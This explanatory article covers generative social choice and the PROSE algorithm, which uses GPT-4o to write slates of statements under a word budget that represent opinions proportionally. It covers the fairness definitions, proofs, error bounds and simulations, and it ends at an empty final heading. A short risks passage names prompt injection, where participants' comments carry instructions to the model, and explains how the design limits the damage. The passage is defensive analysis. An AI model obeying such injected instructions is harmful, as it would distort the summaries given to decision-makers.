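# Generative social choice and PROSE: writing proportionally representative sets of statements with language models

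## The problem of representing many opinions in a few statements

Generative social choice is a method for summarising the opinions of a large group of people, written in their own words, as a short list of statements. This list, called the slate, gives each body of opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, and "generative" refers to generative AI, since a large language model writes the statements. Sara Fish and six co-authors introduced the framework in 2023. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presented PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

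### From comments to committees

Online consultations create a practical need to represent many opinions in a few statements. On Polis, an open-source platform that public bodies have used in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere, participants write comments on a policy question and mark whether they agree or disagree with other people's comments. Taiwan's government commissioned vTaiwan, a consultation process that uses Polis and led to new rules on ride-sharing and financial technology. A busy discussion can produce thousands of comments, but the officials who receive the results have time to read only a few lines.

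Polis's main method is to list the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment on the list comes from the first set. To soften this problem, Polis also clusters participants by opinion and shows comments that set each cluster apart. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has produced interesting results, but it does not guarantee a representative summary.

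One approach treats the task as an election. Each comment is a candidate, each agreement is an approval vote, and the short list is a committee with k seats. This is useful because voting theorists have studied how to elect committees from approval votes since at least the 1890s and have precise definitions of what it means to treat a minority fairly.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed the relevant definition, justified representation (JR). If n voters are filling k seats, a group of n/k voters is intuitively large enough to deserve a seat. When at least n/k voters all approve of the same candidate, JR requires the committee to include someone whom at least one of those voters approves of. With 100 voters and five seats, the threshold is 20 people. The 49% in the Polis example are well above that threshold but are left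 unrepresented, so a plain count of approvals fails JR.

JR is a weak requirement because the committee need only include one candidate approved by one member of the group. Aziz and colleagues also considered stronger versions, but found that no committee can meet them for some sets of ballots. JR can always be achieved with a simple procedure called Greedy Approval Voting, which elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves of that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters.

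On real platforms, almost nobody votes on every comment. In the Taiwanese ride-sharing discussion, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on 10.57 of them. Halpern and colleagues proved that deciding in advance which comments each participant sees would require an impractical number of votes, and designed an algorithm that uses earlier votes to choose which comments to show new participants. Even with this algorithm, the committee can only contain comments that somebody wrote.

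### Every possible statement as a candidate

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, dropped that restriction. They illustrate the problem with it using the 2016 Brexit referendum. The ballot offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so no compromise could win, however many people might have preferred one. In their framework, every well-formed, on-topic statement is a candidate. Participants are agents, and each agent i has a utility u_i(α) for each statement α, which measures how well α captures that agent's view.

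Nobody can print all possible statements on a ballot, so the algorithm has to work without seeing the candidates or the utilities. It can only ask two kinds of question:

- A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), asks how much agent i likes statement α. The exact answer is u_i(α).
- A generative query, GEN(S, r), asks for a new statement. Given a group S, the exact answer is the statement that makes the r-th highest utility in the group as large as possible.

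The number r sets how broad the statement has to be. In a group of 40 agents, the query with r = 40 is for the statement that maximizes the utility of the least satisfied member, so everyone's view counts. With r = 20, it is for the statement that serves half the group as well as possible, regardless of the rest. With r = 1, it is for a statement that some single agent loves, whatever the other 39 think. Boehmer and colleagues later reversed the query by fixing the level of utility and looking for the statement that the most agents approve at that level.

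A language model can attempt both jobs, but nobody can prove much about how well it does them. Fish and colleagues therefore split the work. They first assume an oracle that answers every query perfectly, and prove what an algorithm can guarantee with its help. Then they implement the queries on a real model and measure how close its answers come to the oracle's. They describe the theory as "future-proof" because better models will come closer to the oracle. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. That fairly describes the algorithm with its oracle, but the guarantee does not apply to a slate written by an actual model.

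### Balanced justified representation

Justified representation (JR) is too weak for choosing statements. Suppose three statements must represent three agents. Agents 1 and 2 both approve α and α′, and agent 3 approves β and β′. The slate {α, β, β′} satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one statement on it, but agents 1 and 2 make up two thirds of the group and approve only one of the three statements.

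Voting theory usually handles this with extended justified representation, which lets a large group claim several seats. It assumes that an agent's satisfaction is the sum of the values they give to each statement on the slate, and Fish and colleagues think this is wrong for statements. In their example, two agents share two slots. Each agent has a specific statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and both rate two vaguer statements at 2. Adding the values favours the vague pair, which gives each agent 4, over the specific pair, which gives each agent 3. But a reader learns more about what the two agents think from the specific pair.

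Their alternative is balanced justified representation (BJR). It gives each agent exactly one statement as a representative, and each statement an equal share of the agents. Formally, a slate satisfies BJR if there is a way of matching agents to its statements, with n/k agents (up to rounding) for each, such that nobody can find a coalition S, a statement α and a threshold θ for which

- S contains at least n/k agents,
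- every member of S has utility of at least θ for α, and
- every member of S has utility below θ for the statement they are matched to.

In the three-agent example, each statement in {α, β, β′} must be assigned one agent, so agent 1 or agent 2 gets β or β′, which is worth nothing to them. That agent would rather have α, and one agent is a large enough coalition when n/k = 1, so the slate violates BJR. In the two-agent example, only the specific pair satisfies BJR.

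Without the single threshold θ, a more natural rule would forbid any coalition whose members would all be better off with α, whatever level each starts from. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate satisfies that rule. In their counterexample, two groups of three agents share a slate of three statements, so one group gets at most one statement. Preferences within each group form a cycle, so whichever statement the group gets, two of its members would both gain by switching to another. A common threshold rules out many of these objections, because one member is already as well off as the other would be after the switch.

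BJR implies JR, but some slates satisfy BJR and fail extended justified representation, while others do the reverse. Adopting BJR means accepting the view that representation depends on each person having one good statement.

### Process 1

The algorithm that achieves BJR, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, is closely related to Greedy Approval Voting. With 100 agents and five statements, it runs as follows.

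1. Ask the generative query for the statement that best serves 20 of the 100 agents, in the sense that the least satisfied of those 20 is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 agents who like it most, match them to it and remove them.
4. Repeat with the remaining 80 agents, then 60, 40 and 20.

The proof considers any coalition of at least 20 agents who all have utility of at least θ for the same statement α′. The process eventually removes everyone, so there is a first round in which it removes a coalition member. The whole coalition is still present at the start of that round, so α′ would give at least 20 remaining agents utility of at least θ. The generative query returns the best statement, so the statement it returns also gives its top 20 agents at least θ. The removed coalition member is among those 20 and therefore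 has a representative worth at least θ, so the coalition has no valid complaint.

This guarantee holds against every statement anyone could write, not just those that came up in the discussion. But it does not ensure that everyone gets a good statement. The last 20 agents are whoever is left over, and if they have little in common, their statement may suit them poorly even though BJR is satisfied.

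The first generative query must include the opinions of all the agents, which may be more text than a model can process. Smaller queries do not preserve the guarantee in general. Suppose that, with the same 100 agents and five slots, a query can cover only 16 agents. Everybody approves one popular statement, and for every possible set of 16 agents there is a niche statement that only those 16 approve. When queried about any 16 agents, the oracle may return their niche statement, which is as good for them as the popular one. Five niche statements cover at most 80 agents, leaving at least 20 unrepresented even though they all approve the popular statement. Fish and colleagues also prove that an algorithm whose queries cover an eighth of the population can fail unless it makes exponentially many of them.

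Real opinions presumably have more structure than this. If they have enough (a finite VC dimension, which limits how many arbitrary subsets of people can each have their own statement), querying a random sample of people is enough to achieve BJR with high probability. The required sample size does not grow with the population, but it does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements. Sampling therefore helps in a national consultation but not in a group of 100 people.

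### The queries and pilots on a real model

In the first version of the work, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to answer the discriminative query. The prompt contained a participant's survey answers and five of that person's ratings of example statements, and the model predicted a sixth. Its predictions correlated with the true ratings but were compressed towards the middle of the scale. In the March 2025 version, the average error was 0.93 points, and the predictions put 86.7% of pairs in the right order. Order matters more than the size of the error because Process 1 produces the same slate under any rescaling that preserves the order of the ratings.

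The generative query was harder to implement than the discriminative query. A single prompt containing everyone's opinions produced statements that were sensitive to the prompt's wording, barely changed with r, and tended to be "milquetoast". Prompting the model with a few like-minded agents worked better. Fish and colleagues eventually generated candidates from several different groups and used the discriminative query to choose among them. Nobody can check how far the chosen statement falls short of the best possible one, because the best one is unknown.

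"Generative Social Choice" reports a test of the whole process on abortion policy, run on 8 and 9 August 2024. Participants were US residents recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Answers that looked careless or machine-written were screened out. One group of 100 supplied opinions, from which the process wrote five statements. A different group of 100 then rated the statements from 0 to 6. The mean rating was 5.31, and 84 people in this second group felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented.

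A slate from a single GPT-4o prompt scored 5.15, so an ordinary request to a strong model already does fairly well on this measure. But the mean is a poor way to detect the failure that BJR is meant to prevent. If 80 people gave a 6 and a neglected 20 gave a 3, the mean would still be 5.4. As a more direct test, Fish and colleagues looked for coalitions that would have done better with a different statement, and found none with more than nine members, fewer than the 20 needed for a violation.

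The November 2023 version of the paper reports different figures, from a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Boehmer and colleagues still describe that pilot, in which 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. It was probably an easier test, because 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or user control unprompted in the opinion survey, and four of the five statements dealt with those themes. A journal version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026, according to Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*.

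### What the 2023 method left open

Boehmer and colleagues call this implementation largely a proof of concept. Its user must choose the number of statements in advance, without knowing how many distinct opinions there are. It also doesn't control the length of the statements. The five in the chatbot slate came to about 300 words, while a busy official might want only a few lines. PROSE replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, and its fairness standard is a version of BJR that takes length into account.

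The method also requires a lot of input from participants. In the chatbot pilot, each participant answered four open questions and rated six example statements, explaining each rating in writing. Comments on Polis and reviews on websites don't include this information. The 2023 theorem assumes exact answers to both queries. Because the predictions are off by almost a point on average, it gives no guarantee about the resulting slate, even of approximate fairness.

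## The word budget, the selection algorithm and its guarantees

Boehmer and colleagues give the slate a budget of B words instead of a fixed number of statements. Each statement α has a length of c(α) words, and the lengths on the slate may add up to at most B. The same structure occurs in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a city should fund within a fixed sum. The guiding principle is that x of the n agents should control x/n of the budget. With 10 agents and 100 words, each agent controls 10 words.

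### Cost-balanced justified representation

Under balanced justified representation (BJR), every coalition needs n/k members to claim a statement. Under the cost-balanced version, cBJR, a coalition that wants statement α needs ⌈c(α)·n/B⌉ members (the brackets mean rounding up). This is the smallest number of agents whose equal shares of the word budget add up to at least the length of α. With 10 agents and a budget of 100 words, each agent's share is 10 words, so a coalition needs three members to claim a 25-word statement.

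The full definition has two slack parameters, b and d. A slate satisfies (b, d)-cBJR if there is a way of matching every agent to one of its statements, with c(α)·n/B agents (rounded up or down) for each statement α, such that nobody can find a coalition S, a statement α and a threshold θ for which

- S contains at least d · ⌈c(α)·n/B⌉ agents,
- every member of S has utility of at least θ for α, and
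- every member of S has utility below θ − b for their matched statement.

Exact cBJR is the case b = 0 and d = 1, and larger values of b or d weaken the guarantee. With d = 2, a coalition has a valid complaint only if it is twice as large as its claim would normally require. With b = 1, its members must fall more than a full point short of θ.

The balanced matching ties the number of words each view gets to the number of people who hold it. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate this with nine agents who hold opinion X and one who holds the opposite. Suppose the budget is 100 words and each opinion has a 10-word statement that its holders rate as highly as possible. A slate with only those two statements gives everyone something they fully endorse, so it passes a version of the standard without balanced matching, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly split. Under cBJR, a 10-word statement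 can represent only one agent, which leaves eight holders of X without a match. Statements covering X therefore have to take up 90 words, even if ten words are enough to express the view, in which case the extra words have to be elaboration or repetition.

cBJR credits each agent with only one statement, though a large group might want several. Boehmer and colleagues respond with a lemma showing that cBJR implies a form of extended justified representation if any two statements can be combined into one that is no longer than the two together and gives each agent at least the sum of their utilities. A large group can then ask for one long statement that contains everything it wants. The condition is hard to meet. It relies on adding utilities, which Fish and colleagues had rejected for statements, and it cannot hold on a rating scale with a maximum, because an agent who rates two statements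 6 out of 6 would have to rate their combination at least 12.

As in BJR, the common threshold θ makes the standard attainable. Without it, even deciding whether an acceptable slate exists is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, name generative social choice as an application and relax a stricter standard of this kind in a different way. They let agents compare whole outcomes without any threshold, and prove that there is always an outcome to which at most a 6.24 · c/B fraction of the agents prefer any given alternative costing c. The previous best factor was 32, and no factor below 2 can always be achieved. The result is loose, because it allows 62% of the agents to prefer an alternative that costs a tenth of the budget. With exact queries, cBJR needs no such factor.

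### The selection algorithm

The algorithm has two settings, a list C of lengths to try and a function f that determines the approval levels at which to make generative queries. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty slate, everyone unrepresented, and the approval level ℓ at the top of the scale.
2. Take the first length x on the list.
3. If at least x words of the budget are unspent, make a generative query for each level in f(ℓ). Each query asks for the statement of at most x words that the most remaining agents approve at that level.
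4. Use discriminative queries to count how many remaining agents approve each candidate at level ℓ, and keep the candidate with the most supporters.
5. If it has at least ⌈c(α)·n/B⌉ supporters, add it to the slate. Match it to exactly that many of them, choosing those with the highest predicted utility, and remove them. Then go back to step 3 with the same length.
6. If it has too few supporters, move to the next length.
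7. When the list ends, or the next length exceeds the unspent words, lower ℓ by one and return to step 2. Stop when everyone has a match or ℓ falls below the bottom of the scale.

The size of the group varies with the length of the statement, so this algorithm fixes an approval level and looks for strong support first. Process 1 had no approval levels because it looked for the best statement for a group of fixed size.

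The "fast" variant of the algorithm sets f(ℓ) = {ℓ}, so it makes one query per length. It tries only lengths that are multiples of B/n, one agent's share of the words. Intermediate lengths add nothing when queries are exact. For example, if each agent's share is 10 words, a 51-word statement and a 60-word statement both need six supporters.

In an example with 10 agents, a budget of 100 words and a six-point scale, the agents form groups of six, three and one, whose favourite statements are 60, 30 and 10 words long. Every agent gives a 6 to their group's favourite and to nothing else. At level 6 and a length of 10, the query returns the single agent's statement. It needs one supporter and has one, so it joins the slate. The next statement joins when the length reaches 30, and it is the favourite of the group of three. At 60 words the group of six gets its statement, which uses up the budget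 exactly.

Now suppose the largest group's favourite statement is 70 words long. It needs seven supporters and has only six, so it is not selected. The other two statements go onto the slate as before, leaving six agents and 60 words. The algorithm lowers the level to 5 and searches again. If all six give a 5 to a 60-word abridgement and no shorter statement does as well, the algorithm adds the abridgement to the slate. All six would prefer the longer text, but leaving it out does not violate cBJR.

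The order of the lengths matters more than one would expect from the theorems. In Boehmer and colleagues' published pseudocode, the loop ends as soon as the current length exceeds the number of words left in the budget. This works if the lengths run from short to long, as they do in the paper's definition of the full range. But in the slides for their ICML talk, the lengths run from B words down to 1, and PROSE's own lists also run from long to short, starting at 80 words. With a descending list, the published loop would fail on the first example above. A query for up to 100 words would return the 60-word statement, leaving 40 words. The current length would still be 100, so the loop would end. The same would happen at every lower level, so four agents would never get a statement.

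Skipping lengths that no longer fit, instead of stopping at them, fixes this problem. PROSE presumably does so, because one of its slates fills about 150 of its 160 words with short statements, which the printed loop could not do with a list that starts at 80. With skipping, the proofs work whether the list is ascending or descending. The order can still affect the slate, because a descending list tries broad statements first and an ascending list favours short statements for small groups.

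### Why exact queries guarantee cBJR

The proof for the fast variant, Theorem 3.1 in the paper, first shows that the remaining agents always have their full share of the budget unspent, because a statement of c words removes at least c·n/B agents. No agents are left at the end, because at the lowest level everyone approves every statement, and a single agent can then claim any statement within their share.

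Suppose that a coalition T has a valid complaint, with a statement α′ and a threshold θ. As in the proof for Process 1, consider the first member of T whom the algorithm removed and the approval level at that removal.

If that level was θ or higher, this member approved their matched statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the complaint. If it was lower, the whole coalition was still present throughout level θ. At that level, the algorithm made a query whose length limit allowed α′. An exact query returns a statement with at least as many supporters as α′, and those supporters' combined share of the word budget covers any statement within the limit. The algorithm would have kept adding statements until it removed someone from T, so it could not have moved to a lower level with T intact.

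### Four kinds of query error

A language model answers neither query exactly, so Boehmer and colleagues define approximate queries with four error parameters.

- β is the largest error in a discriminative query. The prediction lies within β points of the agent's true utility.
- γ is the share of the best possible support that a generative query achieves. At γ = 0.8, it finds a statement with at least 80% as many supporters as the best one.
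- δ is a loss of utility in the generative query. The statement's supporters may approve it only at level ℓ − δ when the query specified ℓ.
- μ is a loss of length. A query with a limit of x words only has to compete with statements of up to μx words. Boehmer and colleagues added this parameter because GPT-4o often writes less than its word limit allows.

Suppose a generative query with γ = 0.8, δ = 1 and μ = 0.5 requests a statement of at most 40 words at level 5. If the best 20-word statement has 30 supporters at level 5, the query must return a statement of at most 40 words that at least 24 agents approve at level 4. The generative and discriminative queries are both exact when β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

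These limits apply to every query the algorithm might make. An average prediction error of about one point, which Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-4, therefore does not mean that β = 1. A few large misses would make β much higher.

When γ is the only error, the fast variant still satisfies (0, 1/γ)-cBJR, so a coalition has to be larger by a factor of 1/γ for the guarantee to cover it. But misjudged utilities can make the results much worse. Suppose β = 1, and at level 6 the generative query returns a statement that everyone would truly rate 6. The discriminative query predicts 5 for everyone, so the statement has no supporters at level 6 and the algorithm rejects it. At level 5 the fast variant makes a new query, which may return a different statement with a true utility of 5 and a predicted utility of 4. This can repeat down to the lowest level, leaving everyone with a statement worth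 1 to them.

The "complex" variant prevents this by repeating its earlier searches. At level ℓ, it makes generative queries for ℓ and every higher level. When it reaches level 5 in the example, it again requests a statement that people approve at level 6. The result still has a predicted utility of 5, which is now high enough to add it to the slate. The complex variant also tries every length from 1 to B, because the length it needs may not be a multiple of one agent's share. For example, if μ = 0.5, the algorithm is guaranteed to match a 23-word statement only if it allows 46 words, and 46 may not be such a multiple.

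With 80 agents, 160 words and six levels, one full pass takes up to 480 generative queries in the fast variant and 3,360 in the complex one, and each query may involve several calls to a language model. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) cite the number of model calls as a reason to use a different method when a chatbot has to consult simulated people while it answers.

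### The guarantee with errors

The main result, Theorem 3.2, is that the complex variant satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. This variant does not require the size of the errors as input.

The utility term comes from three losses. The generated statement may be worth δ less to its supporters than the one they wanted. The discriminative query may underestimate their utility for it by β, so the statement may join the slate only at a level β + δ below θ. When the algorithm then picks the agents to match to it, a prediction may be β too high, so an agent's true utility may be another β lower. The size term has two sources. The generative query may find only a fraction γ of the available supporters, and it may need a statement 1/μ times as long to satisfy them, which takes 1/μ times as many supporters to cover its length in the word budget.

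Suppose that β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.5 on a six-point scale. Then 2β + δ = 3 and 1/(γμ) = 2.5. A group that would need 20 members to deserve a statement under exact cBJR now needs 50, and is protected only against losses of more than 3 points. If at least 50 agents would rate that statement 6, fewer than 50 of them can end up with a statement they rate 1 or 2. If they would rate it only 4, the guarantee has no effect, because the lowest possible rating is just 3 points lower. It also has no effect for any statement longer than two fifths of the budget, because the required group would be larger than the population.

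### What no algorithm can guarantee

These numbers are weak mostly because of limits that apply to any algorithm. Theorem 3.3 shows that with β-accurate discriminative queries and a utility loss of δ in the generative query, no algorithm can guarantee a utility term below 2β + δ for coalitions of the normal size.

The proof constructs queries that prevent the algorithm from identifying a group. Let β = δ = 1 on a four-point scale, and suppose the members of a small group X would all rate one statement 4. Each generative query returns a fresh statement, which some agents would rate 3 and others 1. The discriminative query predicts 2 in every case, which is within one point of both ratings, so the algorithm cannot distinguish between the statements. Whatever slate it chooses, there is a possible group X whose members would rate every statement on the slate 1, a loss of 3 points compared with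 the statement they would rate 4.

Theorem 3.4 deals with support and length. For a slate W with |W| statements, no algorithm can guarantee the size term

(1/μ) · |W| / (γ|W| + 1),

even with exact discriminative queries and however large a utility loss the guarantee allows. The argument is easiest to see with 100 agents, five statements of equal cost and γ = 0.8. Suppose every set of up to 20 agents has a statement that only they approve. The query may return statements with just 16 supporters, 80% of the best possible number. Five of them reach at most 80 agents, and the other 20 get nothing, although they all approve a statement they could afford.

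Both limits hold however many queries an algorithm makes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proves limits on the number of queries needed for a different task, finding one statement that no group has a proportionate claim to veto. Halving the error tolerance in that task roughly quadruples the number of discriminative queries needed.

A gap remains between this lower bound and the guarantee. With γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.5, the algorithm guarantees a factor of 2.5, while the lower bound rules out a factor of 2 for a slate of five statements and about 2.35 for a slate of 20. The two converge as the slate grows. The gap arises because the algorithm accepts a statement only if its supporters make up its full share of the agents, which is 20 people when there are 100 agents and five slots. Even if 22 people agree on some statement, the query might return one with only 18 supporters,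 which the algorithm would reject.

Proposition 3.5 closes the gap when all statements have the same length, by lowering the required number of supporters to nγ/(Bγ + 1), where B is now the number of statements. That is 16 in the example. Five statements then account for 80 agents, and too few remain to form a coalition larger than the lower bound allows. The paper prints the resulting size term as B/(Bγ + 1) − ε, but the minus should be a plus, because the printed version would contradict Theorem 3.4 and the proof supports only the weaker claim with a plus. The modified algorithm also requires the value of γ, which nobody can measure for a real model.

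### A simulation with known errors

The theorems describe the worst case, so Boehmer and colleagues also ran a simulation small enough to compute exact answers, then added errors to them. The simulation has five issues, with five possible positions on each. A statement takes a position on one or more issues and uses one unit of the budget for each. For each issue in the statement, an agent gains 2.5 points minus the distance between their position and the statement's. There are 60 agents with random opinions and a budget of 15 units, so a statement needs four supporters per issue, or 20 if it covers all five.

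The researchers compared the fast and complex variants with a "uniform" variant in which every statement covers all five issues, so that all statements are the same size, like seats in a committee election. For each level of error, they ran 100 instances and counted how many produced a slate that violated exact cBJR.

| Errors | Violations: uniform | Violations: fast | Violations: complex | Mean utility: uniform / fast / complex |
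|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 / 4.49 / 4.49 |
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 98 | 65 | 45 | 3.36 / 3.86 / 4.26 |
| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.7 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 2.96 / 3.15 / 3.44 |
| β = δ = 3, γ = μ = 0.55 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 2.79 / 2.62 / 2.95 |

The uniform variant fails in almost a third of instances even with perfect queries, which is good evidence for letting statements vary in length. Its mean utility there is the highest of the three, so the mean alone would not have revealed the problem. With small errors the complex variant is clearly the best, but it still produces a violation in 45 of 100 instances. With larger errors nearly every slate has a violation.

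These counts include every violation of exact cBJR, however slight, so they are consistent with Theorem 3.2. On average, the violations were much milder than the theorem allows. But the errors in the second row are small relative to the possible utilities in this setting, which range from −7.5 to 12.5. An error of one point is a much larger share of a six-point scale.

The errors in the table are also random. When Boehmer and colleagues instead made each query as bad as its parameters allowed, the complex variant's advantage grew. At the largest errors, its mean utility was 2.46, against 0.88 for the fast variant. This worst-case test is more relevant if language models err systematically, as they may well do, for instance by misreading everyone who holds an unusual view. Boehmer and colleagues nevertheless relied on the fast variant's good results under random errors when they shortened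 PROSE's list of lengths to save money. Theorem 3.2 assumes that the algorithm tries every length, so it would not cover PROSE as they ran it even if GPT-4o's errors were known.

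## How PROSE answers the queries with GPT-4o

PROSE takes a word limit for the slate and free text from each participant, such as a product review or a comment on Polis. GPT-4o has to infer the rest of each participant's views from that text.

### Predicting how well a statement fits

Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models rate short, generic statements more favourably. Under a word budget this is a serious flaw, because short statements also need fewer supporters, and a slate could fill up with truisms. PROSE's discriminative query therefore combines two ratings from GPT-4o, each from 1 to 6:

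- agreement, which is how much of the statement the participant would agree with, and
- specificity, which is how many of the details in the participant's text appear in the statement.

The predicted utility is

agreement − coefficient · (6 − specificity)/5.

The coefficient was 1 in all the experiments, and a higher value favours more detailed statements.

PROSE calculates both ratings by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probability that GPT-4o gives each one as the next token (a word or part of a word), rather than using only the digit that GPT-4o writes. For example, if GPT-4o gives 60% to "5", 30% to "4" and 10% to "6" for agreement, the agreement score is 4.8. If specificity is 2.3, the deduction is 3.7/5 = 0.74 and the utility is 4.8 − 0.74 = 4.06. This participant counts as a supporter at approval level 4 but not at 4.5.

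With a coefficient of 1, the deduction is at most one point. Someone who fully agrees with an empty statement (agreement 6, specificity 1) has a predicted utility of 5, the same as for a fairly detailed statement with agreement 5.4 and specificity 4. The correction can change which of two statements ranks higher when a person mostly agrees with both, but it doesn't keep generic statements off the slate.

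### Writing candidate statements

For the generative query, Boehmer and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at picking out groups of people with similar opinions. PROSE therefore forms the groups with conventional algorithms and uses the model only to write a statement for each group.

To measure how similar two people are, PROSE represents each person as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it computes in two ways. The first applies an OpenAI embedding model to the person's text. In the second, a language model lists brief statements covering every issue that anyone raised, and PROSE draws 50 of them. A version of the discriminative query that uses less compute then rates each person's agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the 50 ratings form the embedding. PROSE presumably includes the second method because text embeddings reflect subject matter as well as opinion, so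 two people who disagree about the same side effect may get similar embeddings.

Four procedures, called generators, each choose a group of agents. For a limit of x words, the first three each choose ⌈x·n/B⌉ agents, where n is the number of agents and B is the total word budget. With 80 agents and a budget of 160 words, they choose 10 agents for a 20-word statement.

- TagNN picks a remaining agent at random, together with that agent's nearest neighbours.
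- WeightedNN forms a neighbourhood around every agent and draws one of them, with probabilities that give each agent a similar chance of inclusion. Otherwise people with unusual views would rarely appear.
- ClosestCluster builds a group around each agent by repeatedly adding whoever keeps the group tightest, then draws one group, favouring the tight ones.
- PreviousBest finds the earlier statement with the most supporters at the current level and takes those supporters as the group.

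For each length and approval level, PROSE runs every generator twice, which gives eight new statements. The first three generators use each embedding once. The prompt includes the texts of everyone in the group and instructs GPT-4o to write "a short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance", in great detail and without listing viewpoints. This should help avoid the bland statements that Fish and colleagues got from a single prompt.

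Only PreviousBest uses the approval level. The others request the same kind of statement at level 5.5 as at level 2, and the level matters only when the discriminative query counts supporters. PROSE then compares the new statements with all earlier ones that fit and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters. Reusing earlier statements also provides some of the protection of the complex variant, because a good statement that GPT-4o underrated at a high level is still available at a lower one.

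Adding candidates cannot break the proofs as long as each is at most x words long. The proofs require the winning candidate to have enough supporters to justify x words. If an added candidate wins instead of the query's own answer, it has at least as many supporters, so it has enough for its length too. A candidate longer than x words could have the most supporters and still have too few for its length.

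### Where the settings depart from the theorems

With 80 agents and 160 words, the theorem for the fast variant requires a query for each of the 80 even lengths from 2 to 160. PROSE tries 17 of them, the longest being 80 words. For the Polis data, with 41 agents and 164 words, it tries 12 lengths instead of 41.

For statements of up to 80 words, the omitted lengths raise the required group size by at most 19% with exact queries. In the worst case, 21 of the 80 agents agree on a 42-word statement, the longest that a group of 21 is entitled to. The nearest lengths on PROSE's list are 40 and 50. Their statement is too long for the 40-word query, and the 50-word query may return a 50-word statement with 21 supporters when it needs 25. A group of 25 would be safe, by the same argument that proves the theorem. There is no such bound for longer statements, because PROSE never requests them. The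 approval levels are also coarse, in steps of half a point down to 3 and a full point below that, so an agent can lose up to another point.

PROSE also sets a minimum statement length of 10 words for the drug reviews and 8 for the Polis comments, and lifts it only at level 0. A ten-word statement uses up the shares of five agents, so smaller groups generally have to wait until the end, although cBJR entitles even a single agent to a two-word statement. By then few words are left, and one of the slates ends with the single word "Disappointing."

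The theorems are a good reason to design the algorithm this way, but they do not apply to the slates that PROSE produced, both because of these settings and because GPT-4o's error parameters are unknown.

### Running cost and risks

Generating a slate took 31 to 65 minutes on a laptop processor, most of it spent waiting for GPT-4o. Each slate used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens but fewer than 100,000 output tokens, because most calls send a participant's text and a statement and return a single digit. With 80 participants remaining, rating eight new candidates takes up to 1,280 such calls. This is practical for an occasional consultation of 80 people, but the number of ratings per candidate grows in proportion to the number of participants.

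Boehmer and colleagues name three risks, which they consider especially serious in politics:

- **Bias.** GPT-4o may misjudge what some people think, or write too many or too few statements for a particular view.
- **Opacity.** Anyone can follow the selection algorithm, but not how GPT-4o arrives at a rating or a statement.
- **Manipulation.** Participants' comments go straight into the prompts, so a comment could contain instructions to the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

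The design partly limits the effect of prompt injection. A rating prompt contains only one participant's text, so an instruction injected there distorts only that person's ratings. An instruction injected into the prompt for writing a group's statement could change the statement for everyone, but the statement would still need enough predicted supporters. Bias is harder to contain because the same model writes the statements and predicts who will support them. Boehmer and colleagues intend the method at most to inform decisions.

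### Fairness token by token

The model that writes the candidates limits what can appear on the slate. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, call this a new form of agenda control. They criticize the 2023 method, which assumes that the model's response to a prompt is the best statement. PROSE compares many candidates, but GPT-4o writes them all, so the concern about agenda control still applies.

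Blair and Larson apply a fairness rule while the text is being written. They represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and treat the probability it gives to the next token as that person's support for that token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the person's utility for the whole statement. In an example from the version published in 2026, a supporter of solar power and a supporter of nuclear power complete a sentence that begins "We should".

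| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio is best for both people, so any sensible rule selects it. When no statement is best for everyone, Blair and Larson choose a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of the participants' expected utilities. This lottery is in the "ex-ante core". For example, if a group containing 30% of the participants could assign 30% of the probability however it liked, it still could not make one of its members better off without making another worse off.

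The guarantee covers only the statements that the procedure lists. Two options for each of 50 tokens give more than 10¹⁵ statements, so Blair and Larson group tokens into blocks to reduce the number. They prove that the resulting lottery can be worse than the best one by any factor. They also found a "somewhat low" correlation between the utilities and 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. Because the probabilities multiply, longer statements tend to score lower. PROSE has to correct much the same preference for brevity.

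Most users would want one statement rather than a lottery. For them, Blair and Larson offer a search, without a guarantee, for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. On three test issues, the search outscored the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and chooses between them by vote. However, the search had an advantage because the model and measure that guided it were also used to grade the results.

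### Sampling and vetoes

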